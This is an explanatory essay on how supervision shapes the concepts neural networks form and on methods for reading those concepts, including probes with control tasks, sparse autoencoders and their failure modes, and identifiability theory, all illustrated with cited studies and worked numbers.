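# How supervision shapes the concepts a learned system forms, and whether people can read them

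## Supervision, representations and concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. The network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, or vector. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the colour values of every pixel and eventually computes a vector of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, from which its last layer computes an answer such as "heron". The vectors that a network computes at a given layer are its representation of the inputs at that layer. People often keep these vectors and ignore the final answer. A network used this way is called an encoder, a function f that maps each input x to a point f(x) in a space with d coordinates. Each coordinate is called a unit, or neuron.

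Training determines what the coordinates of a model's vectors stand for. Nobody chooses this in advance, but the people who run the training influence it through the information they supply. Researchers first studied how strong this influence is, and whether people can read what the vectors encode, on image models, where they can train the same network with and without labels and compare the results. Language models raise the same questions in another form, because they learn first from unlabelled text and then from feedback.

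### What people supply, and how much

Supervision is information about the desired answer that people supply for training. Its kinds differ in how much people specify, and this paragraph describes them from most to least, using a collection of bird photographs as the example. For concept labels, annotators mark each property on a list (hooked bill, striped wing) as present or absent in every photograph. For class labels, they name only the species, from a list fixed beforehand. For captions, they write a free sentence and choose what to mention. For preferences, a person compares two of the system's outputs, such as two descriptions of the same bird, and picks the better one without giving a reason.

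In self-supervised learning, people supply no answers. The training program hides part of the data, such as a patch of a photograph or the next word of a text, and the network has to predict it. *A Survey on Self-supervised Pre-training for Sequential Transfer Learning in Neural Networks* (Mao, 2020) classifies this as unsupervised learning because the targets come from the data rather than from annotators.

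Love (2026), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning*, treats the two kinds of learning as ends of a continuum, with the label as one more feature of each example. Learning is supervised if training counts only errors on the label, and unsupervised if it counts errors on every feature equally. Errors can also be weighted anywhere between these extremes. In Love's example, a student who is told after each mammogram whether there was a tumour learns to tell scans with tumours from scans without. A clustering program without that feedback groups the scans by shared visual patterns, and its groups may or may not line up with tumours.

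Information theory sets an upper limit on how much information each kind of supervision can carry. A choice among K alternatives carries at most log₂ K bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Supervision for one example | Worked case | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | yes or no for each of 100 properties | 100 bits |
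| Class label | one of 1,000 classes | log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits |
| Caption | 10 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 133 bits |
| Preference | the better of two answers | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| None | no answer from a person | 0 bits |

A label carries the most information only when every answer is equally likely beforehand. If annotators pick the first of two answers nine times in ten, each label carries about 0.47 bits on average. The total information in a dataset's labels is also small. The standard version of ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the research on image models, has 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, according to *PASS* (2021). At 10 bits each, its labels total roughly 13 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes.

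Targets computed from the data can contain far more information. A hidden patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with three colour values of 8 bits per pixel, can contain at most 6,144 bits. Mao cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who compared the information available to a learner to a cake. A reward is the cherry, with one number per attempt; labels are the frosting, with 10 to 10,000 bits per example; and self-supervised targets are the cake itself, with up to millions of bits.

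None of these figures determines which distinctions a network learns. The bird photographs could be labeled with 1,000 species or with the 1,000 places where they were taken. Either set of labels carries at most 10 bits per image, but a network would learn different things from each. Captions can carry more bits than class labels, but they specify less about which distinctions to learn because they aren't drawn from a fixed list of categories. Even a class label doesn't specify which property of the image it corresponds to. Odaibo (2019) points out in *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?* that a classifier may separate the classes by features other than the ones its annotators had in mind.

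The number of bits in the supervision can matter little. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 7,500 mathematical word problems while allowing only a handful of its parameters to change. One version imitated worked solutions. The other wrote four answers to each problem and received a yes or no for each, which gave it at most 4 bits per problem on each of three passes, or 90,000 bits in all. With 13 trainable parameters, the yes-or-no version reached 91% accuracy and the imitation version reached 83%. With 120 parameters, they reached 95% and 84%.

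Morris and colleagues hypothesize that worked solutions contain many more bits than rewards do, but that only a fraction of those bits are relevant to getting the answer right, and the model has no way to separate them from the rest. They also raise the possibility that similar problems appeared in this model family's earlier training. If so, the few bits of reward mostly selected an ability that was already there.

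### What people still decide when there are no labels

The zero in the table refers only to the number of answers. People who train a network without labels still choose the images, the alterations it must ignore, and the architecture.

In *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, Lao (2026) points out that a photographer who centres an object has already marked it as important, and that a dataset's collectors repeat that judgement when they keep the picture. A web search for "tiger" returns mostly centred animals in standard poses, and a search for "cup" returns many cups with the handle to the right. Lao also compares versions of DINO, a family of self-supervised image encoders, and finds that accuracy on ImageNet rises with more object-centred training data but drops with more generic data. Some of that drop may be due to the choice of test, since ImageNet pictures are themselves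 mostly object-centred.

Other researchers had admitted the same about their own field. *Divide and Contrast* (2021) concedes that self-supervised learning on ImageNet is not completely self-supervised. *ReCo* (2022), a paper on outlining objects in images, notes that some methods in that area are called "unsupervised" even though they start from a network trained on ImageNet's class labels, because by convention the word there means only that nobody labelled individual pixels.

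People shape what a network learns more directly when they choose how to alter its training images. Many self-supervised methods make two altered copies of each image, cropped or recoloured at random, and train the network to give both copies nearly the same vector. Someone who includes recolouring has decided that the network should ignore colour. Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, therefore describes the choice of alterations as a type of supervision. That choice can be wrong for a later task, as in Love's example of a learner that ignores colour and then faces a task in which colour is vital.

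How much an image encoder depends on hand-picked alterations to its training images varies with scale. Earlier studies had found that dropping a single alteration lowered ImageNet accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) retrained DINOv2, a later member of the DINO family, using only cropping and masking. With a large enough training set and a longer run, it reached 84.0% on ImageNet. On one set of chest X-rays, removing the hand-picked alterations raised the score from 80.0 to 82.5. This is good evidence that people can stop specifying most of what an image encoder should ignore. People still influenced the 84.0% result through the training data, a larger version of ImageNet whose images they had collected by category.

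Architecture is the least visible of the three choices. Some methods force the data through a narrow layer and train the network to rebuild its input from what gets through, so the layer's designer decides how much the network must discard. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, links this point to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning algorithm beats any other on unseen cases when averaged over all possible data, so every successful one contains assumptions. Not all assumptions are human preferences, however. Lao grants that some come from geometry, motion or the order of events in time. For example, a method that learns depth from how a scene shifts as the camera moves relies on facts about space that don't depend on who is using the camera.

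### Is self-supervised learning supervised learning?

Some researchers go further and reject the distinction itself. By the textbook definition, supervised learning fits a function to pairs of inputs and targets, wherever the targets come from. A network that predicts how far an image has been rotated, or which word comes next, fits such pairs. Hernandez-Garcia concludes that ordinary classification and self-supervised tasks are both subcategories of supervised learning, and that the newer terms are mostly "brand names". As anecdotal support, he recalls that LeCun presented similar ideas as "predictive learning" in 2016 and as "self-supervised learning" in 2019. Odaibo would replace the old division with internal supervision, by the data, and external supervision, by labels.

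Lee gives the claim a mathematical form by deriving a self-supervised method from a supervised one. With labels, training should bring the vector of an altered image, f(t(x)), close to the prototype μ of its class, which is the average vector of all images with that label, and keep it away from the nearest prototype of another class, μ′. The quantity to minimise is

−s(f(t(x)), μ) + λ · s(f(t(x)), μ′),

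where s measures similarity and λ sets the balance. Without labels nobody can compute μ. Lee replaces it with the average vector of altered copies of the one image x, puts upper bounds on both terms, and arrives at nearly the same formula as SimCLR, a widely used self-supervised method. At the replacement step the average over all herons becomes an average over one heron, cropped and recoloured. In Lee's experiments accuracy tended to be higher where the two averages lay closer together.

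A theorem by Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, makes the connection tighter. Contrastive training pulls together altered copies of the same image and pushes apart copies of different images. Their supervised variant is identical except that it never pushes apart two images of the same class. For C classes of equal size, the unlabelled loss (the quantity that training minimises) is never below the supervised one and exceeds it by at most

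log(1 + e² / (C − 1)).

The gap can be as large as 0.60 with 10 classes but is at most 0.007 with 1,000. This is because, with 1,000 classes, only about one in a thousand of the images that training pushes away belongs to the same class, so leaving those out hardly changes the sum.

The result supports the formal argument less than the paper's title suggests. Nothing in the supervised variant pulls images of two different herons together. More importantly, the bound holds for every way of sorting the images into equally small groups, including a random one. Luthra and colleagues also prove that if a network could place its vectors anywhere, the best solution for the supervised variant would put all images of a class on a single point. Together, the two results imply that a network that collapses 1,000 random groups of photographs onto 1,000 points comes within 0.007 of the best possible unlabelled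 loss. The loss alone therefore doesn't explain why images of herons end up together, so the explanation must lie in the images, the alterations and the architecture.

In reply to the formal argument, Love accepts that the algorithm behind language models is supervised, but adds that no teacher tells the model what to draw from the text. People wrote every word the model learns to predict, but no one listed categories for its vectors to separate. Love's two claims are compatible, since one concerns the form of the computation and the other concerns who chose the categories. The second matters more for which concepts a system forms, and the answer varies from case to case. The reply is weakest for ImageNet without labels, where people chose the categories, collected images to fit them, and then withheld the names.

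### Four senses of "concept"

Whether a network has formed a concept depends on how "concept" is defined, and definitions vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts, and allows for concepts that have no human name. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that research on naming neurons usually uses the term more narrowly, for a text description that people can understand. Under such definitions, researchers look for four different things.

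In the broadest sense, a concept is a grouping of inputs. A network has the concept "heron" in this sense if it gives herons neighbouring vectors or the same answer, regardless of how it computes them.

Requiring a single neuron to represent a concept is a stricter test. By a common criterion, a neuron represents a concept if its activation alone is enough to classify whether an input has that concept. Many neurons don't meet this criterion for any concept because they respond to several unrelated ones.

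A direction is a weighted combination of units, and a network can encode a property along a direction even when no single neuron tracks it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats both neurons and directions as things to explain. Researchers look for directions with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the vectors, and with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions without labels. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature as any subspace of the representation (a direction or a set of directions). Under this definition, further evidence is needed to show whether a feature means anything.

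Finally, a concept may be an internal state that drives behaviour. The test is to change the state, leave the rest of the computation alone, and observe whether the output changes. Joshi and colleagues use a language model's refusals as their example. If a probe can predict from a layer's vectors whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable there, but the vectors might only reflect some earlier state that causes the refusal. If replacing the vectors changes whether the model refuses, that is evidence that they play a causal role.

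A property that a network encodes but has no use for fits some of the four senses and not others. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built such cases. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision. Then they froze the networks and trained a probe to read the tense of new sentences from the vectors. In one network the probe was right 82.8% of the time, against 82.9% for a network trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from word vectors that an earlier training run had produced. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

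In their cleaner, artificial version, the inputs were strings of letters, and the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The experimenters inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, after the first position, so it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the vectors were shorter.

If a concept is a grouping of inputs, such a network has a concept of "contains c" only in a thin sense. An outsider can use a probe to sort the strings by whether they contain c, but the answers of a network that solves the task do not depend on this. The experiments do not show whether a single unit tracks the letter, because the probe reads all units at once. They also do not show whether a direction in the network's activations tracks it, because the probes had hidden layers and could pick up patterns that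 no weighted sum would reveal. A linear probe that succeeded would show that such a direction exists.

The letter almost certainly does not drive the network's behaviour, but the probe does not strictly establish this. The design shows that the property was useless for the task. To show that the network does not use it, researchers would have to erase it from the vectors and find the answers unchanged. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews work of this type, in which researchers measured the effect on a model's main task and found that properties they could decode accurately did not always have a major causal effect. On Joshi and colleagues' account, a positive result from an intervention supports the claim that changing this state alters refusals under the conditions tested, but leaves open whether the state is the model's only mechanism for refusing and whether the effect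 would persist with a new kind of prompt.

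## How features are found and named

Methods for inspecting a representation differ in how many labels they need, apart from any used to train the network. A probe needs labelled examples of every concept it tests for. Clustering and sparse autoencoders find groups or latents without labels, but someone still has to work out what each one represents. Researchers now use language models for much of this work.

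### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe is a classifier with a single layer. Given a vector h, it computes a score for each of K possible labels. The K scores are Ah + b, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a list of offsets. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only A and b, and the probe's accuracy is the fraction of new inputs it labels correctly.

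A probe's high accuracy may mean that the vectors encode the concept, or only that the probe learned the task from its own training labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to tell the two apart. They trained probes on vectors from ELMo, an early language model, to give every word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "heron" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then calculated the probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

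| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because it is easier to tell from the first layer which word is present.

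Critics have questioned what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that a baseline is needed but objects that random tags are unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probing method reached 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The control score is also supposed to depend only on the probe, but it depends on the vector too, because a vector that identifies its word already contains most of what the control task requires.

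These objections make a single selectivity figure hard to interpret. They matter less for the table, because all three probes use the same vectors and differ only in their capacity to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy. But no baseline helps with a concept that nobody thought to label.

### Dividing up the vectors without labels

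Clustering is the simplest way to look for concepts without labels. In k-means, a common method, a person chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the vectors that represent the inputs. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A person then looks through each group and names it. A serious restriction is that every input has to go into exactly one group. A photograph of a heron flying over water could belong with herons, birds in flight or water scenes, but k-means can assign it to only one of them.

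A sparse autoencoder allows several dictionary entries to apply at once. It rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, and that only a few features are present in any one input. Each vector h would then be a sum of a few directions. The autoencoder's first part, its encoder, computes an activation for each of m latents, where m is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in h:

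z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the activations:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

whose first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and whose second penalises activation, so that most latents stay at zero for any given input. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

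Newer variants enforce sparsity differently. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest activations for each input, BatchTopK autoencoders apply that limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

There is some evidence that a tiny fraction of the resulting latents match categories people already use. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained autoencoders on every layer of DINOv2 and checked which ImageNet classes activated each latent. They compared these sets of classes with WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns that places, for example, orcas and grey whales under "whale". For 479 of the 491,520 latents, the classes that activated the latent made up more than 99% of the classes in the smallest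 WordNet category containing them all. Only 6 of the same number of random directions met this threshold, and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original units did. A latent that responds to just one class also gets a perfect score on this measure, but in one late layer 90 latents exactly matched groups of several classes, including whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

### Naming a latent from its inputs

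WordNet can supply names only for categories it contains. A more general method is to look at the inputs that activate a latent most and describe what they share. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard automated version of this method to latents from a language model. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, was given up to 15 passages with the strongest activations and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions". A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini received the description and 100 passages. Half of these activated the latent, at varying strengths, and half were random passages that did not. The copy predicted which passages activated the latent, and its accuracy was the latent's score. Guessing would score 0.5. The average across 200 randomly chosen latents from a fully trained dictionary was 0.90.

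Including weaker activations is a useful precaution, because the 15 strongest passages may show only part of what a latent responds to. But the random passages make the test easier. If a latent responded only to citations of court cases, the description "legal text" could score nearly as well as the correct one, since few random passages are about law. A description with a high score predicts the latent's activity but may still be too broad.

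### Split concepts, blind spots and changing dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders have several known failures, and some follow directly from the loss. One concept may split across several latents, so that one responds to herons in flight and another to herons standing in water, with none for herons in general. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes this splitting and two other failures. Concepts that often occur together may merge into one latent, and in absorption, a general latent fails to respond to some cases that more specific latents cover.

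Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give an example of absorption in which a latent for words starting with L does not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. Training can favour this because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the vector for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial letter and one for everything else about the word. With a separate latent for each direction, both have activation 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing along the sum rebuilds the same vector with activation √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. The general latent then goes unused for this word, and anyone who relied on it to find words starting with L would miss "lion".

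In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order but different random starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximise average similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, 30% of about 131,000 latents were shared.

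Even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in no other. Many of these unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a description score of 0.865, and had no close counterpart in a second dictionary. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with the older penalty on total activation were also more stable, and earlier studies that used them with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the vectors but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

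More recent work suggests that this instability may be less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independent run. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing the vectors and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface features of the text. In a synthetic case where the true features were subspaces of several dimensions, different runs recovered the same subspace but chose different directions within it. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore be about which directions to use within a subspace that they all find. This is still a problem for anyone naming individual latents, because the names are attached to those directions. *Diminishing Returns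 of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### Tests that partly random dictionaries pass

Agreement between runs would matter less if some other test could show that a dictionary had found the right features. In the first of two checks on the usual tests, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, some often and most rarely. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally frequent, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild its vectors well from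 mostly wrong directions. The artificial features were independent of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues expect a real network to be a harder case.

Their second experiment used Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, where nobody knows the true features. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents with one part fixed at random values. In some, the decoder directions could not change at all; in others, the encoder weights could not. A third kind allowed each decoder direction to move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The headline scores for these baselines came close to those of fully trained dictionaries:

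- 0.87 against 0.90 for automated naming;
- 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying a labelled concept from the activations of the best single latent;
- 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, for example changing latents so that the model places Paris in Japan while still describing its people as French speakers.

None of these "random" dictionaries was wholly untrained. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component 0.6 times its length that can point in any perpendicular direction after training. Stricter baselines, which kept the decoder or the encoder completely fixed, did worse. With either one fixed, JumpReLU dictionaries reproduced about 60% of the variation, compared with 85% after full training. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7 on naming. Training therefore matters for some of these measures, but the experiment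 does show that a naming score near 0.9 is poor evidence that a dictionary's directions are the network's own. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Matching latents to what people annotated

Klotz and colleagues developed a test that uses human labels to evaluate a dictionary trained without them. They define interpretability as agreement between latents and human-annotated concepts. Their autoencoders took vectors from DINOv2 and from CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures. The annotations came from two datasets: CUB, which has bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object.

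The first step treats each latent as simply on or off for each image and compares it with an attribute. The F1 score combines precision (the share of images with an active latent that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an attribute holds in 8 of 20 images. Latent A fires on 4 of the 8 and nowhere else, so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Latent B fires on 3 of the other 4 and on 1 image without the attribute, so its F1 is 0.5. Matching the attribute to a single latent would select A, a mediocre fit. Klotz and colleagues instead build a coalition of latents. Their procedure picks A, sets aside the images A fires on, and then picks the latent that best fits the rest, which is B. "A or B" fires on 7 of the 8 correct images and 1 wrong one, so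 precision and recall are both 7/8 and F1 rises to 0.875. If the best remaining candidate fires on the last correct image and 2 new wrong ones, adding it would lower F1 to 0.84, so the procedure stops at A and B.

In the experiments, coalitions of up to three latents fitted the annotations better than single latents did for all four types of autoencoder. Joining latents with "or" works for a concept that has split into cases, such as flying and standing herons. It works less well for Klotz and colleagues' own example, in which "striped belly" is split into one latent for stripes and another for the belly, because both latents must be active at the same time.

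F1 also needs a baseline, because a latent can score well without picking out the concept. In the toy case, a latent that fires on all 20 images has an F1 of 0.57, higher than B's. A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a latent that matches a concept by chance, and untrained dictionaries did score higher as they grew. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size.

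A latent may match a label well only because it responds to things that often appear with the labelled object. For the label "sports ball", one latent's four strongest images all showed tennis, but one contained no visible ball. To separate an attribute from its surroundings, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds, with a solid breast changed to a spotted one, for instance, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed. An edit should switch on the coalition for an attribute it adds and switch off the coalition for one it removes. Each pair counts as +1 if a coalition switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The final score is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones. Some edits are flawed, since the curators rejected about 11% of the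 bird pairs that their automatic filter had passed when they rechecked them blind.

This score dropped almost to zero for an untrained dictionary and for random activations, and the matching score also fell clearly. Three existing measures did worse. One changed little on either collection, another changed little on the birds, and the third gave the untrained dictionary a better score than the trained ones. However, a wholly untrained dictionary is easier to detect than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained ones, so this check doesn't show whether the new scores would detect those too.

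Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents and recommend moderate sizes. On CLIP vectors of birds, BatchTopK dictionaries matched the annotations best at 512 latents and Matryoshka ones at 256. TopK dictionaries matched the annotations better as they grew to 2,048 latents, but their score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply, which suggests that many of the extra matches were coincidental. On everyday scenes, matching levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 latents, and most types did worse on the edited pairs beyond that size.

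The pattern has exceptions. JumpReLU dictionaries declined less than TopK ones on the birds, and the decline was milder with DINOv2 vectors. Matryoshka dictionaries trained on DINOv2's bird vectors did best on the edited pairs at the largest sizes. Overfitting may explain some of the decline, since the larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries became worse at rebuilding vectors of new bird images. The result is a sensible guide to dictionary size for similar image collections, but weak evidence about what size to choose for a large language model.

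### Assumptions built into a dictionary

Other failures come from assumptions in the autoencoder's design. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, show that standard autoencoders favour directions that are nearly perpendicular. The encoder computes all activations in one step, without adjusting each for what the other latents explain. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the vector lies exactly along the first, simple projection also gives the second an activation of 0.9, although the first accounts for the whole vector. Related concepts may well have directions this close.

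Costa and colleagues' alternative picks the best-fitting direction, subtracts its contribution from the vector and repeats the search on what remains. On images of handwritten digits, it first chose entries resembling whole digits and then added pen strokes. The standard autoencoders did not build digits from coarse to fine.

For image models, the standard loss also assumes that concepts appear in neighbouring parts of a picture independently of each other. Encoders such as DINOv2 cut a picture into square patches and compute a vector for each. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out that the loss adds up the patches one by one, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged. In real images, though, grass or a staircase usually covers many adjacent patches. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predicted its vector better than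 the same number of patches taken from random places in the image. A dictionary that ignores this can end up with a "grass" latent that misses some of the grass, while other latents respond to the missing pieces.

Mencattini and colleagues' remedy splits the activations of each patch i into a smooth part sᵢ and a local part rᵢ. For neighbouring patches i and j, it adds a penalty proportional to ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖², which discourages the smooth part from changing between patches. The local part is instead encouraged to vary, so it can represent edges and small objects. On DINOv2 vectors, they found the best latent for each annotated class and divided its F1 by that of a linear probe. This ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4% for TopK dictionaries, and it also rose for the other three types. The reconstructed vectors became less accurate, mostly in fine spatial detail. The penalty assumes that neighbouring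 patches have similar content, which suits grass better than scattered small objects, so the local part has to represent those objects.

Even with this correction, the best latents reach only about two thirds of the F1 of a probe trained on labels, and Klotz and colleagues' dictionaries also stayed well below their probes. The vectors therefore contain distinctions that people have labelled but that no single latent or small group of latents isolates. A dictionary finds only what fits its assumptions about sparsity, angles and space. The features that probes miss are harder to count, because some latents match no annotation and there are no labels to score them against. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of these latents capture low-level or background properties of the images. To test this with a probe, someone would first have to guess the properties and label examples of them.

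## Whether unlabelled data can settle which concepts form

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same vectors can produce different dictionaries, and it is hard to tell which is right, if either is. Similarly, the network itself could learn everything a collection of unlabelled photographs shows about which images are common and which are rare, and still divide up the images differently from a person. Whether the data allow this is a mathematical question, with an exact answer for simple models of how data arise.

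### What identifiability means

Suppose each image is generated from a few hidden variables, called factors. For photographs of a heron, they might be the bird's size in the picture and the brightness of the light. Let z be the vector of factors and g the function that turns them into an image x, so that x = g(z). A learner that sees only the images fits its own model, with factors z′ and a function g′. The fit is perfect if g′(z′) has the same distribution as g(z).

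A family of such models, all with invertible g, is identifiable up to a set T of permitted changes if every perfect fit recovers the true factors up to a change in T:

g′(z′) and g(z) have the same distribution ⟹ g′⁻¹ ∘ g belongs to T.

The function g′⁻¹ ∘ g generates an image from the true factors, then uses the learned model to infer factors from that image. T must include at least reorderings of the factors, since a learner can list them in any order. For encoders, the definition requires f ∘ g to belong to T for every encoder f that minimises the training loss. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, distinguish this from results that compare two learned representations. Two networks can agree with each other even if neither matches the factors behind the data.

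The larger T is, the harder it is for a person to read the result:

| Permitted changes | What the encoder recovers | How to read a single factor |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering, sign flips, rescaling | each factor in its own unit | look at one unit |
| Rotation or reflection | all factors, with distances intact | find the right direction |
| Any invertible linear map | all factors, with distances distorted | find the right direction |
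| Any invertible function of a group of factors | the group as a whole | train a probe, perhaps with hidden layers |

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone is not enough to learn a disentangled representation. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its coordinates. For any d > 1 independent factors with joint density p(z₁) · … · p(z_d), there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but each coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

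Two standard normal factors are enough to show the idea. Suppose size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables. A second model that starts from u, rotates it back and applies g will produce the same images with the same probabilities. A heron with size 1 and brightness 1 has u = (1.41, 0). If the bird grows to size 2 in the same light, u becomes (2.12, −0.71). Both coordinates change because size, a single variable in the first model, is a mixture of two unnamed variables in the second. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the two models are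 equally plausible to anyone who sees only the images.

More images don't help, because the models produce exactly the same distribution of images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with classification, where some methods are sure to reach the best answer as labelled examples accumulate. The problem doesn't depend on normal distributions either. If size were uniformly distributed, one could convert each value to its percentile, then to the matching value of a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. The problem arises because g can be almost any function. A classical theorem shows that the data would identify the factors if images were just weighted sums of independent factors that aren't normally distributed.

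Rotation is a mild form of the problem, because size is still a direction in the second model and a linear probe could find it. A worse change is to rotate each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, which twists the plane into a spiral. Each point stays on its own circle and the points on each circle stay evenly spread, so the result is still two independent normal variables, but no direction corresponds to size any more.

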